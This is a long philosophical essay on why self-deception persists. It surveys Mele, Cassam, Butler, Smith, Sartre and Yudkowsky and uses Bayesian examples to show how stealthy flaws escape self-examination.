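# Why self-deception persists

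## What self-deception is and what it means for it to persist

Self-deception is holding a false belief against the balance of one's own evidence because of a wish, a fear or some other motive. Philosophers argue about how it is possible, while psychologists and economists study how it works and how long it lasts. In *Real self-deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1997) describes an ordinary case. Don, an academic, has just received a rejection notice from a journal. He hopes that the referees were wrong, reads their comments, and decides that they misunderstood a crucial but complex point, though their criticisms are sound. A few weeks later, Don rereads the paper and the comments more impartially and sees that the journal was right.

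Don's mistake about the paper counts as self-deception rather than ordinary misjudgment because his hope caused it. Without that hope, he would easily have recognised what the comments showed. In *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (2012), Mele retells the case with a man called Rex, who recognises his mistake within days. Both men are invented, so their recovery times are not data, but nothing in the concept makes self-deception permanent. When it lasts for years, its duration needs a separate explanation.

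Don is wrong about one article, but a person can also be wrong in their self-model, meaning their beliefs about their own abilities, motives and reliability. *Self-Deception Unmasked* (Mele, 2001) begins with surveys of such beliefs. In one, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, 25% of a sample of one million high school seniors put themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others, so most of those students must have been wrong. The surveys do not show which respondents were wrong or why, and a student with little idea of how well other people get along may be mistaken without being self-deceived.

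A blind spot is an error or bias in an agent's judgment that the agent does not know it has. Don has one while he reads the comments, because he thinks he is weighing them fairly. Many blind spots come from causes other than a motive, such as fatigue or a vivid memory.

### Lying to oneself, or judging with a bias

The traditional account, which philosophers call intentionalism, models self-deception on lying. A liar knows the truth and intends the victim to believe something else, and on this account the self-deceiver is both liar and victim. The view faces two puzzles. The static puzzle is that Don would have to believe both that he deserved the rejection and that he did not, which seems to be an impossible state of mind. The dynamic puzzle is that he would have to fall for a trick while knowing that he was playing it on himself.

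Intentionalists answer by dividing the person, either over time or within the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), revised in 2023, gives the example of an official who destroys the records of her own wrongdoing and plants false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later she sincerely concludes from the forged evidence that she took no part. She never believes both things at once. Few everyday cases look like this. Don, for example, misreads his letter on the spot. Donald Davidson instead divided the mind. A second reference article, also titled *Self-Deception*, quotes his condition that the state behind the self-deception and the state it produces "co-exist", which means the unwelcome thought remains and keeps supplying the motive.

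Mele's deflationary account explains ordinary self-deception without hidden beliefs or inner deceivers. He points out that people often deceive others by accident. He once told his son that some keys were on his desk, wrongly believing that they were, which gave his son a false belief. A desire can likewise cause a false belief without any plan to produce it. It may lead people to dismiss unwelcome evidence, as Don does, or to read it as good news, as a student named Sid does when he decides that a classmate who refuses to date him is playing hard to get. It may also lead them to focus on pleasant facts or to search where they are likely to find support. These are all forms of motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence in a way biased toward a conclusion one wants.

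Mele draws on an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light consumers. In a study where the reported hazards were modest, the gap among women disappeared, which makes it harder to argue that heavy consumers doubted the claim simply because they knew more about caffeine. The result is evidence of motivated reasoning rather than self-deception, since the comparison does not establish that the doubters were wrong. It also does not establish how they came to doubt the claim. Mele argues that a hostile or careless reading would be enough, and neither requires an intention to deceive oneself.

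George Quattrone and Amos Tversky thought they had found people who held two contradictory beliefs. Their subjects kept a forearm in cold water until they could no longer tolerate it. One group was then told that a higher tolerance indicated a healthy heart, another that a lower one did, and both repeated the trial. Many subjects shifted their tolerance in the healthy direction, and most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky inferred that many of the deniers also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele accepts that many subjects tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but he sees no need for the hidden belief, because the subjects' desire for good news about their hearts and their belief that a shift would be good news explain the shift.

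A more troublesome objection for Mele is that self-deception is selective. People often badly want something to be true without coming to believe it. A driver who hears frightening noises from the brakes on a steep mountain road wants the brakes to be sound, but is unlikely to conclude that they are. Drawing on psychological work on everyday hypothesis testing, Mele answers that people require more evidence for a conclusion when wrongly accepting it would do them more harm. Misplaced trust in the brakes could be fatal. Wrongly thinking well of oneself may do little harm, whereas the opposite mistake hurts at once. On this theory, people also stop testing once they are as confident as they need to be, so they stop early when they need little confidence to accept the flattering answer. Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even when one error would be much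 more harmful than the other, self-deception is not guaranteed. Some of Mele's defenders concede this and doubt that a complete explanation of each case is possible.

The two accounts differ on what it takes for self-deception to persist. If Davidson is right, the self-deceiver has to keep avoiding an unwelcome thought for as long as the deception lasts. If Mele is right, the person may never have believed the truth, and only has to keep judging the evidence for the false belief leniently.

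### Mele's conditions, for acquiring a belief and for keeping one

Mele does not offer a full definition. He offers conditions that are jointly sufficient, so a case that fails one of them may still be self-deception. He listed four in 1997 and had added two more by 2012, in response to critics. In plain words, a person enters self-deception in acquiring a belief if:

1. the belief is false;
2. the person treats evidence bearing on it in a way that some motive has biased;
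3. this biased treatment causes the belief, and does so by a normal route rather than a freak one;
4. the evidence the person has at the time gives more support to the opposite;
5. the person consciously believes that there is a significant chance of being wrong;
6. the belief results from reflective, critical reasoning, and the person is wrong to think that reasoning properly directed.

The fifth condition is meant to satisfy critics who think self-deception always involves inner tension. Mele disagrees and would count an untroubled Rex as self-deceived. The sixth requires a blind spot, which helps answer the philosopher Richard Holton's objection that someone who readily admits to ignoring awkward facts is wilfully ignorant rather than self-deceived.

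Mele does not regard the fourth condition as necessary either. He imagines Betty, a campaign worker who hopes that her candidate is not sexist. She searches his voting record for reassurance and asks her own colleagues about him, and the evidence she finds may well favour him. Mele still counts her as self-deceived, but she does not meet the narrower definition given at the start, because her belief no longer goes against the evidence she has. A person who avoids evidence thoroughly enough can therefore stop meeting the narrower definition while holding the false belief just as firmly.

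Mele wrote the list for acquiring a belief, but he holds that people can also enter self-deception by keeping a belief they already have. In one example, Sam has had good reason for years to trust his wife, Sally. Then she starts coming home late about two nights a week and finding excuses to go out alone after dinner, and a close friend tells Sam that people have seen her with a Mr. Jones at a theater and a lounge. Sam still believes that she would never have an affair. He may reason that a guilty woman would avoid being seen, so Sally's public outings are evidence of her innocence. He may even suggest an innocent explanation to her and wait for her to agree.

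The conditions about biased treatment, the balance of evidence and conscious doubt apply unchanged to keeping a belief, and those about falsity and reflective reasoning need only a change of verb. The causal condition changes more, because biased treatment must now be the reason the belief survives. This is harder to establish, since an old belief can also survive through habit or lack of interest. If we say that Sam still holds the belief because of the bias, we are claiming that Sam would have given it up without the bias.

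### What persists, and what keeps it in place

When Don changes his mind about his article, he loses a false belief, but he may keep the way of judging that produced it and misread the next rejection letter too. He may also remain ignorant of that fault, since "I was wrong about that paper" is a smaller admission than "I misread criticism when I am hoping for a different answer". The false belief, the faulty way of judging and the ignorance of the fault can each persist after the others are gone. People who lower an inflated estimate of themselves after seeing a test score may keep the habit that inflated it. Conversely, a writer may know that she is vain about her drafts and still overrate the current one. Having some faults may make them harder to discover, as Jean-Paul Sartre and, more recently, Quassim Cassam have argued.

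Someone whose way of judging is faulty can still notice evidence. Van Loon (2018), in *Responsibility for Self-Deception*, argues that self-deceivers of Mele's kind respond to reasons, in that they recognise contrary evidence and react to it, but without giving up the belief. Don must notice that the comments threaten his view before he can look for a way round them, but he need not notice that they outweigh all the evidence on his side.

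Beliefs can also last equally long for different reasons. A belief is self-sustaining when it helps cause the conditions that keep it in place. If a man wrongly thinks he is a good driver, his belief may last for decades because other people always brake in time and nobody complains. His belief doesn't cause their silence, since a bad driver with a low opinion of himself would have heard no complaints on the same roads either. But if his confidence leads him to turn down a lesson with an instructor who would have told him the truth, the belief is helping to preserve itself.

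It is often hard to tell whether a self-deceptive belief sustains itself or is sustained by something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who insists that she is doing well in biology and never looks at her test results because, she says, she knows she missed nothing. If that is her real reason, her belief keeps her from seeing the evidence. But she also dreads the results, and dread could produce both her confident claims and her avoidance. In that case, fear would sustain the belief without any help from the belief itself.

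To separate the two, an observer would have to change only the belief and see whether the person treats the evidence differently. Suppose a friend shakes Ellen's confidence without making bad results any more or less frightening. If she now looks at her results, her confidence had been keeping her from them; if she still avoids them, dread was enough to keep her away. The observer could also supply the evidence regardless of what the person believes, as experimenters do when they let people cheat on a test, ask them to predict their next score, and then show it to them. A belief that relied on avoiding evidence should then fade. If it survives, it may depend on how the person interprets the evidence, and the observer would still have to find out whether confidence makes that interpretation lenient.

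### How fast a belief ought to change

To call a belief stubborn, one needs a standard for how quickly it should give way. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, provides one. It is easiest to use with odds. A person who is 90% sure of being skilled at something holds odds of 9 to 1 in favour. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule is then a multiplication:

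new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a skilled person fails at a given task with probability 0.2, and an unskilled person with probability 0.6. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. A learner who is 90% confident of being skilled starts at odds of 9:1. If failures are independent, each one divides the odds by three, so three failures take them to 3:1, then 1:1, then 1:3. A second learner also starts at 90% but discounts every failure, giving it a ratio of 0.9.

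| Failures so far | Confidence, ratio of 1/3 | Confidence, ratio of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 25% | 87% |

Mele suggests that readers who prefer to think in degrees of belief should take "believes" to mean a confidence above 0.5. By that measure, the first learner stops believing in their own skill at the second failure, and the second learner stops at the 21st.

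Discounting is sometimes correct. A ratio of 0.9 would be right if skilled people failed 54% of the time and unskilled people 60%. An author who thinks that referees reject good papers almost as often as bad ones is making a similar claim, which is sometimes true. Three rejections also carry less information if the referees share a prejudice, because the rejections are then not independent. The second learner is mistaken only if the real failure rates are 20% for skilled people and 60% for unskilled people, and the evidence available to the learner indicates this.

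In that case the harm can go beyond slowness. With those rates, a success has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4, or 2. Suppose an unskilled person makes ten attempts and succeeds at the expected four. If they give every result its proper weight, they end up about 16% confident that they are skilled. If they count successes in full but give failures a ratio of 0.9, they end up about 99% confident.

A fixed discount on failures makes a belief last longer, but not self-sustaining. The ratio stays at 0.9 however confident the person is, so a long enough run of failures will still wear the belief down. The belief becomes self-sustaining if the person discounts failures because they are confident, since the discounting then helps maintain their confidence.

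The source of the discount is disputed. In *Agency After the Fact*, Elena Giorgiana Roşu (2023) imagines someone who receives bad feedback on a project. They readily change their mind about the difficulty of the task, the competence of the evaluator or the time available, but not about their own ability, even though the evidence bears equally on all of them. Roşu proposes that people protect the beliefs they use most to explain their experience. She offers the case as an illustration, without data. Mele would explain the discount by what the person wants and which mistake they most want to avoid. Either account could explain why a person with the first learner's evidence ends up with the second learner's confidence.

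## The argument that some flaws hide themselves

A learner who discounts their failures too heavily could put the mistake right by noticing it. They would have to look back at how they weighed their results, ask whether they would weigh another person's results the same way, and accept the answer. Philosophers have offered several reasons why people often fail to do this. Most of them fit the following argument:

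1. People have to use their judgment to find a fault in their judgment. They must be willing to be wrong, pay attention to unwelcome facts and hold those facts to a fair standard.
2. Some faults damage these abilities or keep people from using them.
3. People with such a fault therefore tend to miss it when they examine themselves.
4. People do not set out to correct a fault that they have missed, so the fault survives self-examination.

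The conclusion applies only to self-examination. Other people may still point out the fault, and some faults may fade without anyone noticing them. For example, a man who hears every comment as an insult may grow more secure with age.

### Why a closed-minded person may not find out

In *Intellectual Vice and Self-awareness*, Quassim Cassam (2015) imagines two people who disagree about immigration. Oliver thinks it harms the economy and wants severe restrictions. Olivia thinks Oliver is prejudiced and closed-minded, while he accuses her of gullibility and wishful thinking. Cassam calls such flaws intellectual vices, meaning character traits, attitudes or styles of thinking that tend to get in the way of effective inquiry.

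If Olivia is right, Oliver might discover this by a method that the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes in *Epistemic Injustice*. A person who suspects that prejudice has influenced some of her judgments looks for signs of it and adjusts. Cassam replies that only someone who is already fairly humble, open-minded and clear-headed would do this. Oliver is not open-minded enough to take seriously the possibility that Olivia is right. A complacent person would probably not begin, because he assumes there is nothing to find. Cassam calls closed-mindedness and complacency stealthy vices because they impede their own detection.

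He contrasts them with carelessness. A careless bookkeeper makes mistakes, but her carelessness doesn't necessarily stop her from noticing how many clients write to complain. If she is also arrogant, she may dismiss the complaints, but then her arrogance keeps her from seeing that she is careless. The difference is probably one of degree, since a very careless bookkeeper might lose the letters. Still, the contrast limits the argument to faults that affect how people look for faults.

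Oliver would also find it hard to accept Olivia's diagnosis because doing so would undermine his own opinion. He cannot easily believe that immigration harms the economy while also believing that he thinks so only out of prejudice. An open-minded person would face the same difficulty, but would be more willing to give up the opinion. People find it easier to admit that prejudice shaped an opinion once they no longer hold it.

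Oliver is wrong about himself if he thinks he is open-minded, but he is self-deceived only if some motive helps to keep him wrong, and closed-mindedness could do that without a motive. Cassam sets out his case more fully in "Stealthy Vices", published in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective as part of an exchange about Benjamin Sherman's work. It also matters whether Oliver's good opinion of himself helps to keep him wrong. In the same exchange, Alfano (2015), in *Becoming Less Unreasonable*, quotes the American politician John Boehner calling himself "the most reasonable, responsible person here in Washington". Alfano thinks it likely that people who consider themselves reasonable find it harder to recognise and correct their own mistakes. If so, Oliver's belief that he is open-minded helps to keep him closed-minded, which in turn protects the belief. Alfano offers this as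 a plausible worry, not as a measured effect.

José Medina makes a similar case about whole groups. In *The Epistemology of Resistance* (2013), he describes active ignorance, which people help maintain through habits such as arrogance, intellectual laziness and closed-mindedness. Supplying a missing fact may not cure it, because the same habits affect how people receive the fact. They may also be ignorant of their own ignorance. For example, a manager who says he never notices race may overlook how colleagues treat a black employee and regard his failure to notice as fairness. He then has no reason to ask what he is missing, and if most people around him share his position, they are unlikely to ask either. Medina therefore puts much of his hope in friction with people whose experience differs.

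### Judging others well and oneself badly

In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, first published in 1726, the clergyman Joseph Butler described people who judge well except when judging themselves. His main example comes from the Bible. King David committed adultery with Bathsheba and then had her husband Uriah killed. Almost a year later, the prophet Nathan told him about a rich man who owned many flocks but took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David was furious and declared that the rich man deserved to die, and he didn't realize the story was about him until Nathan told him.

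David could already tell right from wrong. He condemned the theft of a lamb at once, yet as far as the story tells, he had until then felt no remorse for something much worse that he had done himself. Butler thinks that milder forms of this are very common. People mock follies they are well known for themselves, and they hear moral advice and wonder why others do not follow it. It never occurs to them to ask whether the advice applies to them, partly because they seldom examine themselves and partly because self-love makes them assume that all is well. Butler asks how long a trusted friend could fool even a very intelligent person, and says that people trust themselves more than any friend.

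Thinking harder may not help either. Butler says some people attend so closely to their own interest that they overlook the plainest points on the other side. When they deliberate, they look for reasons to justify what they did, so reflecting at length can make them more confident without exposing the fault.

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), argues that people's ability to judge their own conduct changes over time. Before acting, they are too agitated to see what they are doing as an indifferent observer would. Afterwards they are calm enough to judge fairly, but doing so is painful, and they often avoid thinking about whatever would count against them. Smith concludes that people judge themselves worst when it matters most. He also uses this against philosophers who believed in a special moral sense. He argues that such a sense ought to perceive a person's own passions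 most accurately, because they are closest to it, but people judge their own passions less accurately than those of others.

According to Smith, we sometimes do more than look away from our faults. We deliberately revive old resentments and so "persevere in injustice, merely because we once were unjust". Suppose a man has cheated his brother out of an inheritance. He is afraid that he would see the theft clearly if his anger cooled, so he keeps reminding himself of his brother's past offences. The renewed anger distorts his view of the theft, and this cycle could go on for decades. But shame and fear drive the cycle, and it might continue even if he doubted that he was in the right. It is therefore clearer that he is working to sustain his false belief than that the belief sustains itself.

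### Accepting weak evidence and inventing false rules

A person can also look at the evidence but hold it to too low a standard. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre calls lying to oneself "bad faith" and describes a woman on a first date with a man whose intentions she understands very well. She wants to put off deciding how to respond. When he says that he finds her attractive, she treats it as a respectful compliment. Then he takes her hand. Pulling it away would spoil the evening, but leaving it there would be a kind of consent. She leaves it there without noticing, because she is absorbed in talking about life in general.

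Sartre asks how people manage to believe the stories they tell themselves. He answers that they settle in advance what will count as a good enough reason, resolving to demand little and to be satisfied when they are barely persuaded. They do not do this deliberately, and they could not admit to it. Mattey (2002) explains in *Bad Faith*, his lecture notes on Sartre's chapter, that a person who recognised the decision as a bad one would be telling a cynical lie, so people must make the decision itself in bad faith.

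Sartre also thinks that all belief falls short of certainty, which gives people in bad faith an excuse. A coward who wants to think himself brave may notice that he is not quite convinced, but he can tell himself that nobody is ever quite convinced of anything. He can also dismiss the thought that he is a coward as only another belief. If he later reviews his reasoning, he will probably apply the same lax standard and find nothing wrong.

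Mele's self-deceivers also accept weak evidence, but only for conclusions they would like to be true, and only when being wrong would do them little harm. Sartre's coward seems to lower his standards for all beliefs. It is hard to see how anyone could live like that, because he would accept weak evidence even that his car's brakes work. A more believable coward would lower his standards for beliefs about his own character but keep them for most other things.

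Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, thinks that laxness of this kind tends to spread. His *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008) starts from the observation that facts are connected. Someone arguing that an intelligent designer made human beings would have to lie about the retina, the brain and the bonds that hold proteins together. It is simpler to misrepresent the theory of evolution, but defending that lie means misrepresenting how science works, for example by distorting what scientists mean by "theory".

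He describes self-deception similarly. A man believes that there is a dragon in his garage. When someone asks for his evidence, he says that beliefs about dragons don't need any. The other person explains that someone who draws a map without looking at the streets will almost certainly get it wrong, and that the same is true of beliefs. The man replies that "almost certainly" still leaves him a chance. He started with one false belief about his garage, and now he also has false beliefs about evidence and probability, which he could use to defend other errors.

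Yudkowsky does not think every false belief has this effect. People who drop a belief when they discover it is false may suffer no lasting harm. The danger comes when they think they should protect the belief from anything that threatens it. He also warns readers not to dismiss an idea about reasoning merely by claiming somebody invented it to protect a lie. They still have to show that the idea is wrong.

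The essay illustrates this process but does not establish how often it happens, and one of its examples was mistaken. Yudkowsky suggested that a geologist would see through someone who picked up a pebble from a driveway and claimed to have found it on a beach. A geologist replied that most driveway pebbles come from beaches. Some falsehoods fit the surrounding facts so well that a person can maintain them without inventing others. The man with the dragon might also stop at his first reply. If he exempts only dragons from the need for evidence, he can reason normally about everything else, and nobody may press him further.

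### Whether detection is impossible or only harder

Cassam says that the virtues needed for critical reflection are incompatible with the vices it is meant to uncover. Taken literally, this means Oliver could not find his closed-mindedness by reflecting. But Cassam also writes of Oliver's level of closed-mindedness, and a person who is closed-minded to some degree may be open-minded enough to have an occasional doubt. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that stealthy faults are harder to detect.

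A fault that is hard but not impossible to detect can last a long time. Suppose that careless people have a 50% chance of discovering their carelessness each time they examine themselves, while closed-minded people have a 5% chance of discovering their closed-mindedness. If each examination is independent, about one careless person in a thousand will still be unaware after ten examinations, compared with about 60% of closed-minded people. After fifty, about 8% of closed-minded people will still be unaware. The true figure could be higher, because a person who reflects in the same biased way every time does not get fifty independent chances. Complacent people, who examine themselves less often, would also take longer to reach fifty examinations.

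By the same numbers, finding no sign of a stealthy flaw is poor evidence against having it. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to be closed-minded or open-minded, then examines herself and finds no sign of closed-mindedness. A closed-minded person would get this result 95% of the time, and we can assume that an open-minded person always would. Her estimate that she is closed-minded therefore falls only from 50% to about 49%. If she had examined herself for carelessness instead, her estimate of that flaw would have fallen from 50% to 33%. Finding no sign of closed-mindedness would not prove her judgment sound in other respects either, since there may be limits on what even a perfectly rational agent can know about its own errors.

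Butler's practical advice fits this result. He says that people who have never caught themselves in self-deceit may almost take for granted that it has misled them badly. Because partiality to oneself is nearly universal, he thinks people should assume they have a good deal of it until close observation gives them reason to think otherwise. Someone who follows this advice can infer the fault from what they know about other people, without noticing it in themselves. But they have to accept that they are probably like other people, which an arrogant person might refuse to do.

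A fault may also affect only part of a person's thinking, so that the person can still detect it. Cassam accepts that Oliver could in theory be closed-minded about other things but open-minded about whether he is closed-minded, but Cassam finds this improbable in practice and does not say why. Butler thinks that faults are often local. Some people judge badly in everything that concerns themselves, but others do so only where a favourite passion is involved, such as ambition or greed, and are honest about the rest. An ambitious man might therefore recognise greed in himself without difficulty. But sound judgment in one area does not automatically correct bad judgment in another. David judged the rich man soundly and still needed Nathan to connect that judgment with his own case.

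Smith thinks people can protect themselves by adopting rules in advance. They see others do things that shock them, hear everyone condemn those things, and resolve never to do them. A man in a rage might believe that his enemy deserved to die for a minor insult if he had never considered such revenge before. But he has already learned to regard it as horrible, and the rule makes him hesitate even while he cannot judge the insult fairly. As long as he keeps to the rule, he does not need to discover that anger has distorted his judgment.

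Rules work best when it is obvious whether someone has broken them. Butler observes that murder and theft have clear definitions, but nobody can say exactly where firm insistence on one's rights becomes oppression. A landlord who would never steal from his tenants may therefore easily persuade himself that he is not too hard on them. Butler recommends the biblical rule of treating others as one would wish to be treated, but admits that people can apply this dishonestly too. Yudkowsky's example raises a further difficulty, since someone determined to protect a belief may change the rule.

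None of these authors measured how much harder it is to find a flaw that hides itself than an ordinary one. Psychologists have approached the question by testing whether unskilled people notice their lack of skill, and whether people see bias more readily in others than in themselves.

### Help from other people and from events

Cassam suggests two ways Oliver might learn about his vices other than by reflection alone. One is to hear about them from somebody else. But prejudice could lead him to reject what Olivia says, however well founded it is. People who accuse others of intellectual vices, which the philosopher Ian James Kidd calls vice-charging, often get the same accusation back. Oliver also cannot defer to everyone who criticises him, because he would then have to accept unfair criticism too.

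Critics can make matters worse by claiming too much. Butler notes that people who are honest in most things but not all are often called complete hypocrites. They know this is untrue, so they conclude that none of it is true. By this reasoning, Olivia would do better to show Oliver one study he dismissed without reading than to call him closed-minded. Nathan was more cunning, because he got David's verdict before David knew the case was his own. This method may fail if the person sees where the story is leading or finds a difference between the two cases.

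The other way is through an upheaval in one's life. Cassam imagines that Oliver has to emigrate and himself becomes a target of prejudice against immigrants. The trauma changes his view of immigration and of himself, and he admits for the first time how prejudiced and closed-minded he used to be. Cassam mentions the term "deep unlearning" for changes of this kind. But he has little confidence in them, because Oliver still has to interpret what happened to him, and if he is closed-minded enough, he may only become bitter and resentful.

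So both routes require some of the open-mindedness that Oliver lacks. They probably require less of it than unaided reflection does, because Olivia or emigrating gives him evidence he would not have looked for. This leaves room for more hope than Cassam expresses. He thinks there is almost no chance in the real world that Oliver and Olivia will both seriously examine themselves, but he bases this on general observation and gives no figures.

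Admitting a fault does not always cure it, either. Cassam compares prejudice and closed-mindedness to other bad habits that people find hard to break. Sartre points out that a person may confess to a fault in order to feel that they have already risen above it. The man who says "I am a coward" can take credit for his honesty and think of the coward as somebody else. This is one reason Sartre does not offer sincerity as the cure for bad faith. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff argue in *'A Perpetually Disintegrating Synthesis'* that his rejection of both sincerity and good faith as ideals is central to his account of the self. Sartre does believe that people can escape bad faith, and calls this authenticity, but he does not describe it in his chapter on bad faith.

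### Whether self-deception is unstable

Several of the same authors describe self-deceivers as uneasy, which they would not be if stealthy faults completely escaped their notice. Butler thinks they often, and perhaps always, suspect that something is wrong. He compares them to people who overspend and never look at their accounts. Such people can truthfully say they did not know how much they owed, but they avoided finding out because they already knew, in a general way, that things were bad. Smith's resentful man also has to make an effort to stay angry, since his anger would otherwise fade.

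Sartre has a more theoretical reason for thinking that self-deception is unstable. Like intentionalists, he models it on lying, but he holds that consciousness is undivided and always aware of itself. People who try to lie to themselves must therefore be aware of what they are doing, and the lie should collapse. Sigmund Freud's followers could reply that a mental censor keeps the truth in the unconscious. Sartre answers that the censor could not select what to repress without recognising it, so the censor would itself be in bad faith, his term for self-deception, and the original problem would arise again.

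Sartre calls bad faith "metastable", meaning it is liable to sudden changes, but he also says it can last and can be the normal way of life for a great many people. These people have abrupt moments of honesty or cynicism and then return to bad faith. He compares being in bad faith to being asleep. People do not fall asleep by reflecting and deciding to, and once asleep they find it hard to wake themselves up.

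A person can be self-deceived for years without any single episode lasting very long. Suppose that a man deceives himself for thirty days on average, has one honest day, and then slips back. He spends about 97% of his time in self-deception. To explain why he stays deceived over the years, we would have to explain why his honest days don't lead to lasting change. Smith's account suggests one explanation, which is that the truth is painful on those days and he wants to stop looking at it.

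The effort that self-deception takes is separate from the tension it involves. Even if Yudkowsky is right that people have to defend one falsehood with others, they need a new defence only when somebody challenges them or they notice a conflict themselves, so self-deception may never become demanding enough to make them give up. The spendthrift can avoid most challenges by not looking at his accounts. His self-deception ends when he runs out of money, but it may take him very little effort until then.

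Sartre assumes that self-deceivers know the truth. If they never believed it, as Mele thinks possible, they have nothing to hide and no lie that could collapse. Cassam's complacent person likewise has no idea that there is anything to investigate. These cases may be more stable than the ones Sartre describes, and they fit the argument about hidden faults better, because a person who feels uneasy has already begun to detect the fault.

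Butler makes practical use of such unease. He advises readers who are satisfied with themselves to imagine that an enemy wants to damage their reputation, and to ask which accusation the enemy would choose and people would most readily believe. They may be innocent of it, but he says they should examine that part of their character first. He thinks almost everyone could answer the question.

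## Can an agent know its own current errors?

Oliver misses his mistakes because he is closed-minded. But an open-minded person with no wish to be deceived also couldn't list the things they are currently wrong about. Suppose a woman believes that polar bears have white skin, when it is black. To put this mistake on her list, she would have to accept that the skin is black, and then she would no longer be making the mistake.

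The underlying puzzle, which the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942, is that "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd even though it does not contradict itself. It can be raining while Moore thinks it is dry, and anyone else can say so without sounding odd. Moore can also say it about himself in the past tense. A common explanation is that the speaker presents himself as believing it is raining by asserting it, and then denies that he believes it.

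The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls such truths blindspots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* defines a blindspot as a consistent proposition toward which a particular person cannot hold a particular attitude, such as rational belief, at a particular time. A blindspot in this sense is a statement, not an unnoticed error or bias as in ordinary usage. But the statement that a person is now making a specific mistake is always a blindspot for that person. A friend can believe it on good evidence, but the same evidence cannot convince the person while the mistake lasts. *Epistemic Paradoxes* calls this "an asymmetry imposed by rationality rather than irrationality".

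### How sure a person can be of being wrong

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, extend the point to degrees of confidence. They distinguish unreliable faculties from anti-reliable ones, which tend to be systematically wrong. A hiker who discovers that her compass needle spins at random should ignore it, but if she discovers that it points south, she should walk the opposite way. An anti-expert about a claim p resembles the south-pointing compass because she is confident of p exactly when p is false.

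Suppose an agent's credence in p, meaning her degree of confidence in it, is x, and x is above one half. Let C be the statement "I am confident of p". If she knows her own credence, she is certain of C. The limit then follows in four steps:

1. She is an anti-expert about p if C is true and p is false, or if C is false and p is true.
2. She is certain of C, so she gives the second possibility a probability of 0.
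3. For the same reason, she gives the first possibility the same probability as "p is false", which is 1 − x.
4. Her credence that she is an anti-expert about p is therefore 1 − x, which is less than one half.

Someone who knows her own credences and is 80% sure of p can coherently give only a 20% chance to being wrong about p. Mele's condition that self-deceivers see a significant chance of being wrong fits within this limit, since she can take that 20% seriously. But very confident people can coherently admit only a small chance of error. As Roush (2017) points out in *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, nobody who knows their own credences can coherently be more than 99% sure of something while giving more than a 5% chance to being mistaken about it.

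Real people do not know their credences perfectly, which loosens the limit. An agent's credence that she is an anti-expert can be at most (1 − x) plus her credence that C is false. If x is 0.8 and she is 95% sure of C, the maximum rises from 20% to 25%. To think herself more likely than not an anti-expert, she would need a credence above 30% that she is not confident of p. That is a lot of doubt about one's own mind, though some self-deceivers may have it.

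Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, describes a case where such doubt is reasonable. Psychologists tell him that, like most people in his culture, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. He reasons that even if he has that credence, the chance that he is the Messiah must be below one in a million. He therefore thinks that a credence he may currently have is too high, which is coherent because he is not certain that he has it. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, also rejects the claim that people can never rationally call themselves anti-experts, and argues that doing so sometimes makes real people more rational.

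### Accepting the diagnosis or keeping the belief

Roush discusses a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. Suppose that she is 80% sure of the diagnosis, and that her records show that 70% of her confident diagnoses are wrong when she is this tired. If she accepts that this figure applies to this patient, her confidence in an embolism must fall to 30%, so she no longer believes the diagnosis that was likely to be wrong. If she remains 80% sure, she has to deny that the figure applies, perhaps because this case was unusually clear.

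Egan and Elga make the same point with the example of a geologist who studies Professor Z's record and concludes that Z's opinions about geology are highly inaccurate. She can believe this comfortably until she learns that she is Professor Z. They argue that she should then change her geological opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert.

Roush objects that this leaves the geologist without a reason to change. She finds no fault with her present views if she says only that she *used to be* an anti-expert, and she is incoherent if she says that she *is* one. One possible reply is that her record is evidence about the rocks as well as about her, because her opinion a moment ago was about those rocks and her opinions on the subject have usually been false. She can treat that earlier opinion as a reading from a faulty instrument and revise it without believing that she is an anti-expert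 now. This leaves open Roush's question of how much weight she should give the record compared with what she can see in the rocks.

Until a person changes their mind, a critic's diagnosis looks to them like a claim about the disputed subject. If Oliver is 80% sure that immigration harms the economy, he must be at least 80% sure that Olivia is mistaken when she says he is wrong. He would have to treat her criticism the same way if his belief were true, so he cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether he is the one in error.

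Oliver might go further and dismiss all contrary evidence in advance. Saul Kripke gave an argument for doing this, now known as the dogmatism paradox. If I know that my car is in the parking lot, then any evidence that it is elsewhere must be misleading, and I should disregard misleading evidence. So if a reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like mine being towed away, I can ignore him. Gilbert Harman replied that once I hear the report, I may no longer know where my car is, and then I can't use that knowledge to dismiss the report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument as a puzzle about losing knowledge, but someone who accepted it could use it to protect a false belief just as well as a true one.

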